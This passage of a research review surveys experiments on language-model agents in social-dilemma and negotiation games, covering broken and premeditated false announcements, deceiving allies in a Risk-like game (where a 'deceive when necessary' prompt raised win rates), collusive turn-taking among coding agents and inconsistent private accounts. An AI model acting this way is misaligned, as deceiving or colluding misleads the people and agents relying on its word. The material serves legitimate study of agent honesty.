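The bottom row is calculated for an agent that ignores its own announcement. Such an agent matches its announcement by chance half the time when there are two options and one time in six when there are six, so it breaks 50% of its promises in three of the games and 83% in the other three. GPT-5-mini's overall rate is exactly the same as this agent's, and those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash are close. These three models seem to have chosen the option with the highest payoff given the other players' announcements and ignored their own. This makes their announcements a poor guide to what they will do, but it is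 not much evidence that they are inclined to lie.

A low rate of broken promises is also hard to interpret. Qwen3-30B broke the fewest promises, but in 81% of the three-player Weakest Link situations it stuck to its announcement even though deviating would have helped it and hurt nobody. It may just have repeated the number in the prompt.

The researchers had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises for awareness, from 1 (the reasoning never mentioned the announcement) to 5 (it dealt with strategy, for example by noting that nobody could observe the choice). For most models, most broken promises scored low, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is unreflective pursuit of payoffs. The setup may have contributed, because the prompt told each model to maximise its outcome and asked for only brief reasoning, and the model had not made the promise itself. Ready-made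 promises also had little effect on people in Charness and Dufwenberg's follow-up to their trust game.

### Promises the models made themselves

In July 2026, much the same team let the agents write their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, used the same six games with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Five agents played ten rounds together, and each round went as follows:

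1. Each agent writes a private plan, saying what it intends to do and what it will announce.
2. The agents announce their moves in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements and a reminder of its own plan, then chooses its move in private.
4. Everyone learns the moves and payoffs. Each agent rates how far it trusts each of the others, from 1 to 5, and sees its ratings when it plans the next round.

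The researchers called a broken announcement premeditated if the agent's plan had already differed from what it announced. The table covers groups in which all five agents ran the same model. It gives the share of announcements they broke and, in brackets, roughly how much of that was premeditated:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
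| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% (–) | 25% (75%) |

No model was consistently honest or consistently dishonest. In the Weakest Link game, Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements, and its agents always made the full effort and earned the maximum payoff of 5. Announcing "I will put in 5" is self-committing in that game, because 5 is the best reply when everyone else puts in 5. But GPT-5.2, with the same payoffs, also kept most of its announcements and earned only 0.62 on average.

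How often agents break their announcements is a poor guide to how well their group does. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, which left each of them with 2 points. Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and got nearly 3 points each, where 3 is the most that all five can get at once. A Llama agent had nothing obvious to gain from this, since each agent does best for itself by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others announce.

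A fall in broken announcements is just as ambiguous, because agents may be cooperating more or may only have stopped promising to cooperate. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second. Its payoffs stayed at 2, so it had stopped promising the cheap dish and kept ordering the expensive one. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements fell from 97% to 5%, while its payoff settled at about 5, which is what players get when nobody contributes. Claude's rate fell from 100% to 8% in the same game, but its payoff rose from 5 to 6.07, which corresponds to an average contribution of about two tokens out of five. Claude's agents were therefore cooperating more as well as announcing more accurately.

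### When different models share a group

The researchers also put one or two agents in a group that otherwise ran another model. These are the average payoffs in the Diner's Dilemma when a single agent of a different kind announced first:

| Single agent | Other four agents | Single agent's payoff | Each other agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
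| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Shi and colleagues think that the models interpret announcements differently. Llama behaved as if an announcement were a commitment, ordering the cheap dish when the others announced they would. GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as cheap talk and ordered the expensive dish. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after receiving everyone else's announcements. Its payoff fell to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

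The explanation is plausible but incomplete. In all-Llama groups, the agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they can't have been following one another's announcements. A habit of ordering the cheap dish would produce similar losses but would not explain why Llama did worse when it announced last. Neither explanation fits the case in which two Llama agents, grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents, finished 2.85 points ahead.

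A payoff gap does not always measure exploitation. The conference abstract of *When Agents Lie* reports gaps of up to 5 points, which is the maximum possible in the Diner's Dilemma, because everyone pays the same share of the bill and the expensive dish is worth exactly 5 more than the cheap one. The full results include a larger average gap of 8.51 in the El Farol game, for a Claude agent among four Llamas. But all-Llama groups nearly always stayed at home and earned about 0 anyway, so Claude could go to the bar without lowering their payoffs.

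Groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 had no gap in the Diner's Dilemma. In the first round, both models announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they always said they would order the expensive dish, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4. This trust would be little use to a coalition, because the models still did not cooperate and went on earning 2 points each.

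### When one word is enough

Talk works much better when the players want the same thing. Madmoun and Lahlou (October 2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four models play a stag hunt: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise the stag hunters got nothing and anyone hunting hare got 3. The agents never chose stag without messages, but chose it 96.7% of the time when each could first broadcast one non-binding word. In groups of two pairs of related models, the rate rose from 52.2% to 100%. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same pattern.

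This stag hunt is more favorable to cheap talk than Aumann's, in which a rabbit hunter gains from a false promise. Here a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so it has no reason to lie. Hunting stag is also less risky. It has a higher expected payoff than hunting hare if the chance that all three others join in is above 30%, compared with 87.5% in Aumann's game.

The instructions may also have helped. When the researchers asked each agent for the word, they told it that its goal was to send a message that would help it coordinate with the others. Agents that sent no messages got no such hint, so the jump from 0% to 96.7% measures the combined effect of the hint and the word.

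Madmoun and Lahlou found a worse result in a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. Talk raised contributions from 48% to 71% of what players could give, but average payoffs fell from 184 tokens to 128. The researchers say that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the researchers multiplied contributions by 4 instead of 1.6, talk raised contributions to 100%, and payoffs rose slightly. With four players and a multiplier of 4, however, a contributor gets back every token it puts in, so talk does not have to overcome any incentive to withhold tokens.

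*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, June 2026) returned to the four-player stag hunt and added a traitor, an agent that always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare. One traitor makes a successful hunt impossible. Of the other agents, 98% hunted stag in the first round and 43% in the second, and the average over all five rounds was 50%.

After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good, while Qwen and Llama usually kept hunting stag. The models that switched averaged 2.42 points a round, and those that persisted averaged 0.45. GPT-4o switched for good in every four-player game but in fewer than half of the games with five or six players.

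El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages the agents could see, this time with no traitor. In a ring, each agent saw the words of two neighbours. In a star, one agent at the centre saw every word and the others saw only the centre's. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four hunted stag:

| Who sees what | Agents told about the arrangement | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees every word | 70% | 100% |
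| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

The researchers conclude that cooperation fails because agents reason about messages they cannot see, not because they lack the information. But in the "not told" versions they also removed the number of players from the prompt, so an agent that saw two friendly words might not have known there was a fourth player. Hidden messages are a less likely explanation for the first row, since neither version hid any messages, yet cooperation was 30 points lower in the version that described the arrangement.

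Messages help less outside the stag hunt. *When Numbers Start Talking* (January 2026) reports that messages made no visible difference in a single-round Snowdrift game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of agents with different assigned personalities cooperated less when they could talk.

Lore and Heydari (February 2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, asked instead whether talk makes behaviour more predictable. They had small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times in each of six settings, such as business or international relations. In half the experiment, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before every move. The researchers measured how far the average cooperation rate in each round strayed from a smooth curve. For Qwen 2.5 7B in the business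 setting, the typical distance fell from 0.41 to 0.005 when the agents could talk. Falcon 3 7B was already fairly steady and changed much less.

A group that always defects would count as perfectly stable on this measure, so the measure doesn't show whether anybody kept a promise. Stability may still matter to a coalition, because even a well-meaning ally is hard to plan around if it is erratic. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (September 2026) extends the design to four games that assign the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in different orders, which changes the incentives but not the scale.

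### Promises to contribute

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, August 2026) studied promises in a longer public goods game. Five agents play 20 rounds. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to give to a pool. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.6 and share it equally among the agents. An agent gets back 0.32 of each token it gives, so it always earns more by giving nothing. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus.

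In groups that ran a single model and had no manager, public messages raised cooperation from 59% to 92%. Grok's cooperation rate rose from 4.5% to 95% when its agents could talk. Any contribution above zero counted as cooperation, but the amounts rose too. Claude's average contribution went from 10 tokens to the full 20. Private messages, which only one recipient could see, were less effective, with average cooperation of 70%. Gemini cooperated less with private messages alone (31.5%) than with no messages (55.5%).

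Qwen Plus, the exception, made 143 explicit promises, such as to give 15 tokens, and broke 19 of them (13.3%). To allow for rounding, the researchers counted a promise as broken only if the contribution missed it by more than 5 tokens or 25%. They report the 13.3% figure beside results from games without any messages, so it is unclear which games the promises come from. When they also counted vaguer statements of intent, Qwen's rate was 20.3% with both public and private messages and 33.5% with public messages alone.

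By these figures, even the least reliable of the six models kept most of its explicit promises. *When Agents Lie* reported far more broken promises in some games, but it counted any difference between what an agent announced and what it did. Both experiments also used repeated games, which gave agents a reason to protect their reputations that a coalition submitting its code only once does not have.

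Enforcement changed Qwen's actions more than its statements. Under a manager who could punish and reward the others, its cooperation rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, but between 13% and 33% of its promises were still deceptive. Other models became less honest when punishment was anonymous. GPT-4o's deception rate rose from 0% to 2.4%.

### Lies, changes of plan and prompts

An agent may break its word because it meant to mislead, because it changed its mind, or because of how the researchers set up the test. A private plan that already contradicts the announcement seems the clearest sign of intent, though the setup of *When Agents Lie* may have encouraged such contradictions. The researchers asked each agent what it planned to do and, separately, what it would say in public. They told it that the plan was private and that it had to maximise its outcome, which suggested that the two answers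 could differ. The agent saw its plan again before it spoke and before it moved, which made it easier to follow it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plan is itself generated text and may not reflect the process that produced the choice.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, tested whether the premeditation came from the agents or from this kind of protocol. They put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources, pursued goals that came with a story, and wrote whatever messages they liked. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy. The agents had shared goals, competing goals or a mixture:

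| Agents' goals | Deceptive share of messages |
|---|---|
| Shared | 28.65% |
| Competing | 21.65% |
| Mixed | 19.31% |

Surprisingly, agents on the same side deceived one another most. This is partly because these figures are shares of the messages agents sent, and competing agents withdrew from conversation and hoarded resources, so they sent fewer messages that could be false. When the researchers counted deception per opportunity to communicate, the difference between shared and competing goals grew from 0.65 standard deviations to 2.22. Agents with a common goal also have little to gain by misleading one another, so some of their false messages may have been mistakes.

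Planning followed the opposite pattern. About one in five deceptive rounds was premeditated among agents with shared goals, compared with four in five among competing agents. In 61% to 93% of the premeditated rounds, the agents sent no deceptive message because they had planned to withhold something instead. In *When Agents Lie*, every agent had to announce a move, so an agent that wanted to hide its intentions had to announce a false one.

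This weakens the claim that language models usually plan their lies, but it doesn't show that the planning question produced them. The settlement experiment used a different model, game and form of message. An experiment that changed only the wording of the planning question would be a better test. The finding about silence still matters for coalitions, because a member can do harm by failing to mention a flaw, as Multicore did with CloneBot.

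Some broken announcements look like honest changes of mind. GPT-5.2 broke 29% of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, and almost none of these breaks appeared in its plans beforehand. An agent may sincerely offer to volunteer, then hear two others offer as well. Its own help now seems unnecessary, and staying out earns 1 point instead of 0. But the other volunteers can reason the same way, and the GPT-5.2 groups averaged −0.73 points a round. The share of broken announcements also rose from 10% in the first round to 38% in the sixth, so the agents may have learned to leave the job to others.

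Prompts clearly affect how often agents deceive, but they don't explain all of the deception. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (June 2026) describes a game in which agents declare whether they will attack and whom. Even when the rules did not permit lying, 44% of declarations were false, and this rose to 65% when the rules permitted it. Most of the increase came from agents naming one target and attacking another, which doubled from 17% to 34%. *Evolving Deception* (March 2026) likewise found that agents in bidding games deceived by default, and that explicit permission made them deceive more without helping them win.

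Prompt framing made almost no difference when the messages were about facts rather than intentions. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B play the biased organiser who reports how much support a coalition has. The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.2 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows, whether the prompt stressed honesty or the model's own payoff. They mostly gave a precise number, inflated by an amount that grew with their bias. A listener who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth, but could not correct a promise to cooperate in this way, because an agent either keeps such a promise or breaks it.

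The cause of a broken announcement affects what the other players can do about it. If agents change their minds after hearing one another, a second round of announcements might produce promises they will keep. If they planned to lie, a second round gives them another chance to lie. If the prompt caused the mismatch, the agent's author can rewrite it, but the other players cannot verify that the author has done so.

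## How do language-model agents treat their allies?

Language-model agents keep most of the private deals they make, but an agent told to deceive its allies can win more often. In the first two experiments below, agents deal privately with partners of their choice over many turns, so they can favour one ally at another's expense or promise the same thing to both. The later experiments include a public negotiation between five parties and a two-player game. In all of them, agents choose each move as they go instead of submitting a program to play for them. They can therefore respond to a betrayal on their next turn, which an author who has submitted a program cannot do. This makes the experiments better evidence of how agents would behave while negotiating a coalition than of what they would put in their code.

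### Alliances in a game with one winner

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a conquest game that resembles the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret objective, to control two particular regions of the map, and the first to achieve its objective wins. Players can see only the territories they hold or border. A turn goes as follows:

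1. The player places new troops on one of its territories.
2. It may open one private negotiation with another player, lasting up to eight messages.
3. It may send up to two troops to another player's territory as support.
4. It may attack its neighbours, except on its first turn.

Nothing enforces a deal. A player cannot use its support troops on its own territory, so it loses nothing directly by sending them, but doing so strengthens a rival.

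In one game, Yellow allied with both Blue and Green while hiding from Blue that their objectives clashed. It then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow, which pretended to forgive Blue, accepted its support, and attacked it on turn 17 to win.

The researchers ran more than 1,100 games, including 82 in which a person played against three agents. They then had agents replay those 82 starting positions without a person, first with a random mixture of six models and then with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest, in the person's place. GPT-5.2 extracted the terms of each deal from the conversation, and a program checked whether the players had carried them out:

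| | People | Mixed agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that produced a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations in which the player deceived | – | 20.2% | 31.2% |

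O'Neill and colleagues conclude in their summary that people were significantly less reliable partners than the agents, but their figures support this only for Gemini. The gap between people and the mixed agents is under five points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 43% of the time.

Gemini kept more of its agreements than the mixed agents did, but it also deceived its partners in more negotiations. An agent can carry out every term of a deal while hiding that it will soon need its partner's territory. A coalition that judged its members only by whether they kept past agreements would miss this kind of deception.

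People also bargained harder than the agents. They promised troops in about one deal in sixteen and were promised troops in about one in three. The agents usually agreed, which made them easy to recruit and exploit as allies.

### What the winning prompts changed

The researchers next added one instruction to a single agent's prompt and had it play three unmodified agents from 162 starting positions:

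| Added instruction | Games won | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| Keep to one partner throughout | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Propose deals that favour you | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Ask for troops | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

Negotiation clearly mattered, since an agent that could not take part in it won only 12.3% of its games.

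The instruction to deceive was to convince others that actions benefiting the agent were also in their interest. It nearly quadrupled the share of negotiations with deception, but the share of agreements kept fell by only about eight percentage points. Most of the added deception was therefore probably misleading persuasion by agents that still kept their agreements. The measurement may also explain part of the increase, because GPT-5.2 judged deception partly from the agent's private reasoning, where an agent told to deceive might describe ordinary bargaining as a trick.

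The agents may not have needed to lie to win more games. The agent told to ask for troops got its partners to promise nearly twice as much support, up from 0.29 to 0.56 promises per deal, while its honesty and reliability barely changed. It won 50 of 162 games, compared with 53 for the agent told to deceive and 36 for the unmodified agent.

These gains are uncertain. The researchers tested five changes, including the ban on negotiation. A strict correction for five tests requires each result to have less than a 1% probability of arising by chance, and none of the differences in win rate meets this standard. The lower win rate of the agent that kept to one partner could easily be due to chance too.

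The instruction to deceive could not help all four agents at once. Each game has one winner, so if all of them received the instruction, they would each win at most a quarter of their games on average. The deceiver's opponents also began each game with no record of its past behavior. If the same players met repeatedly, a reputation for lying might hurt the deceiver more than the lies helped.

### Coalitions among coding agents

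The conquest game makes every ally a rival for the prize. In an experiment by Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, agents had separate jobs and came into conflict only because they shared a computer. Each of five agents had to rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation, without seeing the original code. It could make progress only by running the program and testing its own version. Agents normally had 1,000 credits and a deadline of 25 minutes for each task. They negotiated for computer time in repeated rounds:

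1. Each agent states which place in the queue it wants, for how long, and how many credits it will pay.
2. It gives its reasons.
3. Agents may exchange private messages.
4. Each agent submits a ballot with its preferred order, and a scheduler uses the ballots to assign the time.

The agents wrote code for their jobs, but they competed for the computer through bids, messages and ballots.

The researchers told the agents to treat bids as the main basis for the order. Recent models also made arrangements of their own. Language models acting as judges classified each round, with these results for the first task:

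| Behaviour | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a coalition | 14% | 10% | 27% | 16% |
| Giving up a better option out of loyalty to it | 11% | 1% | 6% | 9% |
| Favouring an ally over an outsider with a similar claim | 2% | 3% | – | 6% |
| Giving inconsistent accounts in separate channels | – | – | – | under 1% |

The other four models were older or smaller, and the judges found none of these behaviours in them.

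A coalition here means an explicit agreement about future rounds. Two agents might agree to take turns at the front, or to support each other whenever their bids are equal. This is a looser commitment than a pledge to submit the same program. These percentages are shares of rounds, not of agents or lasting alliances.

One pair of GLM-5.3 agents shows how hard loyalty is to judge. The first agent gave up the front place in return for its partner's support at their next exact tie. They tied in the following round, each bidding 350 credits for 240 seconds, and the partner's private reasoning put the first agent ahead because of the deal. But in its messages that round, the partner asked to go first and told a third agent that it had put itself first on its ballot. It may have changed its mind before voting. Kumar and colleagues present this as an example of loyalty, but an ally that saw only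 the messages could reasonably have feared a betrayal.

Agents excluded outsiders much less often than they formed coalitions. When they did exclude an outsider, it got the computer later than members with a similar bid and need because it was not part of the deal.

The inconsistent accounts resemble C's double offer to A and B. An agent talked privately with two others and told them different things, or left something out, to keep them from coordinating against it. The judges found this in less than 1% of GLM-5.2's rounds and in none of the other models' rounds. A low rate can still matter in a long negotiation. If the rate were 1% and rounds were independent, about one in four 30-round negotiations would include such an episode.

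GLM-5.3 formed coalitions in 27% of rounds when it had a memory of earlier rounds and in none when it didn't. This fits the theory that repetition can sustain cooperation.

The agents' arrangements also tended to break down, and later in a run agents relied on them less and bid against one another instead. The median winning bid among GLM-5.3 agents rose from 350 credits in the first quarter of a run to 625 in the last. The experiment's design may be part of the reason. After each task, the agents wrote a report that encouraged them to drop any strategy that had not completed the task, and no model completed a task in the first period. Agents could therefore blame coalitions for failures that had other causes. One agent, for instance, told another that rotation deals and late places in the queue had ruined both their deadlines.

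Kumar and colleagues point out that agents taking turns at the front of the queue resembles bid rotation, a form of collusion in which firms take turns winning auctions. But taking turns can also be a fair way to share a computer, and the researchers have not established whether the agents' arrangements helped or hurt the group as a whole. The harm is clearest when a pact between two agents makes a third wait longer than its bid and its need justify.

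### Does reasoning lead to free-riding?

Taking turns requires an agent to give something up now for a later return. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) suggested that models trained to reason at length are worse at this. In a repeated public goods game, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated much less than some conventional models.

Newer results are mixed. In the public goods game from the previous section, GPT-5.2 agents ended up contributing almost nothing, while Claude Opus 4.6 agents contributed about two tokens in five. These models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides how they reason, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

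A better test comes from Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, who ran two models both with and without reasoning. Their game, TASMAN, is a negotiation between five parties, one of which secretly wants the talks to fail. The parties must agree on five issues, each with four options, which makes 1,024 possible packages. Each party privately scores the packages and has a minimum score below which it would do better without a deal. The parties take turns to propose a package, and it passes if four of the five support it, counting the proposer. The last column below combines the two before it:

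| Model | Reasoning | Games that ended in a deal | Deals in which a party accepted less than its minimum | Games with a deal that avoided this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | On | 41.5% | 0% | 41.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Off | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32.0% |

With reasoning on, both models made fewer deals overall but more that suited everyone who accepted them. Most of the deals that disappeared were ones that at least one party should have refused. Judged only by the number of agreements, the reasoning agents would look less cooperative, despite finding better terms.

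The experiment does not directly contradict the 2025 finding. In a public goods game, a player gains by withholding its contribution, and a model that reasons well may find this strategy sooner. In the negotiation, only the saboteur gains from a failed deal. Reasoning may therefore reduce cooperation where players gain by defecting and improve it where the difficulty is finding acceptable terms. Players also gain by defecting in a single-round contest between unreadable programs.

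Kumar and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Luna at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level it used a wider range of arguments about the queue, but it formed no coalitions and returned no favours at either level.

Recent models sometimes make sacrifices for their allies instead of free-riding. In the competition for computer time, the four models that formed coalitions gave up a place for the group's benefit in 3% to 7% of rounds. In one case, a GLM-5.2 agent had made the highest bid but let an ally go first, because the ally said it needed 175 seconds and had less than one second to spare. The GLM-5.2 agent could not check this. The researchers had told agents to keep their remaining time private, so any claim about it was cheap talk, and an agent could have exploited this generosity by exaggerating its urgency.

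### Knowing who the traitor is

An ally who has deceived others before might do less damage if the rest of the coalition could recognise it. Sarker and colleagues tested this by having the same five parties play 20 different negotiations in a row. One was a saboteur, which had a plausible cover story and could disguise obstruction as hard bargaining. In the main version, two of the four honest parties were also instructed to bargain hard, so refusing a deal was not proof of sabotage. In a second version, only one was.

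After each game, every agent rated how far it trusted each of the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. All ratings started at 0.5, and they were the only information an agent carried into the next game. The researchers compared three ways of producing them:

- The agent counts each party's good and bad actions, and a formula turns the counts into a rating. If the running totals are *r* good actions and *s* bad ones, with older games counting for less, the rating is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).
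- The agent scores each party on five fixed measures, such as how often its vote alone sank a proposal.
- The agent chooses its own criteria.

All three worked well. By the fifth game of the main version, agents gave the saboteur their lowest rating in at least 82.5% of assessments, whichever method they used. But this knowledge did not by itself produce significantly more deals. The table shows how often Grok's games ended in a deal in the version with one hard bargainer. Some agents also received advice on how to use the ratings when proposing and voting:

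| Trust ratings | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | – |
| All fixed at 0.5 | – | 49.0% |
| Random | – | 55.5% |
| From counts of good and bad actions | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| From five fixed measures | 37.0% | 58.0% |
| From the agent's own criteria | 45.0% | 68.5% |

The best results were 23 points above those of agents without ratings. Advised agents given the ratings that unadvised agents had formed still had a deal rate 25 points higher on average than unadvised agents, almost the full gain, so the advice did little to make the ratings themselves more useful. The results with random and fixed ratings show that the advice also needed accurate information to work.

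Recognising the saboteur wasn't enough because of the voting rule. A proposal can survive only one rejection, so if the saboteur is certain to reject it, all four honest parties must support it. Any one of them can then block it by holding out for better terms. If an honest party proposes a package and each of the other three accepts it with probability 0.7, it passes only about a third of the time.

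When Gemini 2.5 Flash played the main version with trust ratings, about 90% of its failed games failed because one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in voting against a package that suited every honest party. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it almost never recognised that the saboteur's rejection had made its own vote decisive.

Advice helped Grok act on its suspicions. Its hard bargainers rejected fewer acceptable proposals, and its proposers more often designed packages that could pass without the saboteur's vote. Gemini recognised the saboteur at least as well, in about 98% of assessments when it chose its own criteria, but in the main version no form of trust rating significantly changed how often it reached a deal. In the version with one hard bargainer, its largest gain was 16 points.

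Agents also accepted fewer packages from parties they distrusted, even when the packages were good enough for them. With the five fixed measures, most of Gemini's low-trust votes concerned proposals from honest parties who bargained hard. A coalition that expels anyone who looks obstructive could lose loyal members who only wanted better terms.

Even the successful version of this remedy depends on repetition, so it would not help authors who submit programs only once. The saboteur also always wanted the talks to fail, whereas a free-rider would want the coalition to succeed and might behave well enough to earn high ratings until it had something to gain by behaving badly.

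### Contracts that carry themselves out

Agents can agree to terms that the game carries out for them, instead of predicting which partners will keep their word. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) compared such contracts with informal promises in a game for two agents, Red and Blue.

The agents cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite corner. To enter a red or blue square, an agent must give up a chip of that colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the green corners. An agent that reaches its goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and an agent that doesn't reach it gets nothing.

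On some boards, each agent needs two chips from the other. In the informal version, they can promise to pay for each other's moves, but either can refuse when the time comes. The incentives work out as follows:

1. The shortest route takes six moves. If both keep their promises, each spends four chips on its own moves and two on the other's, has ten left, and scores 70.
2. If Blue pays for Red but Red then refuses to pay for Blue, Red has 12 chips left and scores 80.
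3. Blue cannot reach its goal and scores nothing.

Red gains 10 points by breaking its promise, and Blue loses 70. The agent that needs help last is most at risk of a broken promise, because its partner may already have achieved its goals.

The researchers tested three kinds of contract, which the agents negotiated in up to eight turns before anyone moved:

| Contract | What the agents agree on | How it takes effect |
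|---|---|---|
| Squares, written as code | Which squares each will pay for | The game transfers the chip when the partner moves there |
| Squares, in ordinary language | Which squares each will pay for | A language model reads the whole negotiation before each move and decides whether the deal covers it |
| Points, written as code | How many points, up to 20, one will pay the other for reaching a goal | The game transfers the points at the end |

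Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. In their experiment, six models played on 80 boards, each facing a copy of itself. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are older than the strongest models in the experiments above.

Without contracts, the agents did poorly on asymmetric boards, where Red can finish alone but Blue needs its help. A contract over points gives Red a reason to help. Suppose Red would score 70 alone, and Blue needs one red chip. If Red uses one of its chips for Blue's move, Red finishes with 65 and Blue with 75. If a contract also gives Red 10 of Blue's points when Blue reaches its goal, Red finishes with 75, which is 5 more than it would score alone, and Blue gets 65 instead of nothing. Since Red receives those points only if Blue arrives, it also has a reason to make sure that Blue does.

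Enforced contracts can still fail in several ways. The agents may not agree within eight turns, leaving them without a contract. They may write a contract for the wrong squares. An agent may run out of a chip it promised, and although the game then cuts its score to zero, the other agent still doesn't get the chip. In the version with ordinary language, the judge has to decide what the agents meant by any vague terms. A contract can also hold an agent to a bad deal. If Blue agreed to hand over the full 20 points, it would finish with 55 and Red with 85, and Blue could not back out after reaching the goal.

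Two of these contracts become code that the game executes, so this experiment is the closest to a contest between submitted programs. But the code covers only the promised payments, and the agents still choose every move. And the protection comes from the game's enforcement, which readable code alone does not provide.
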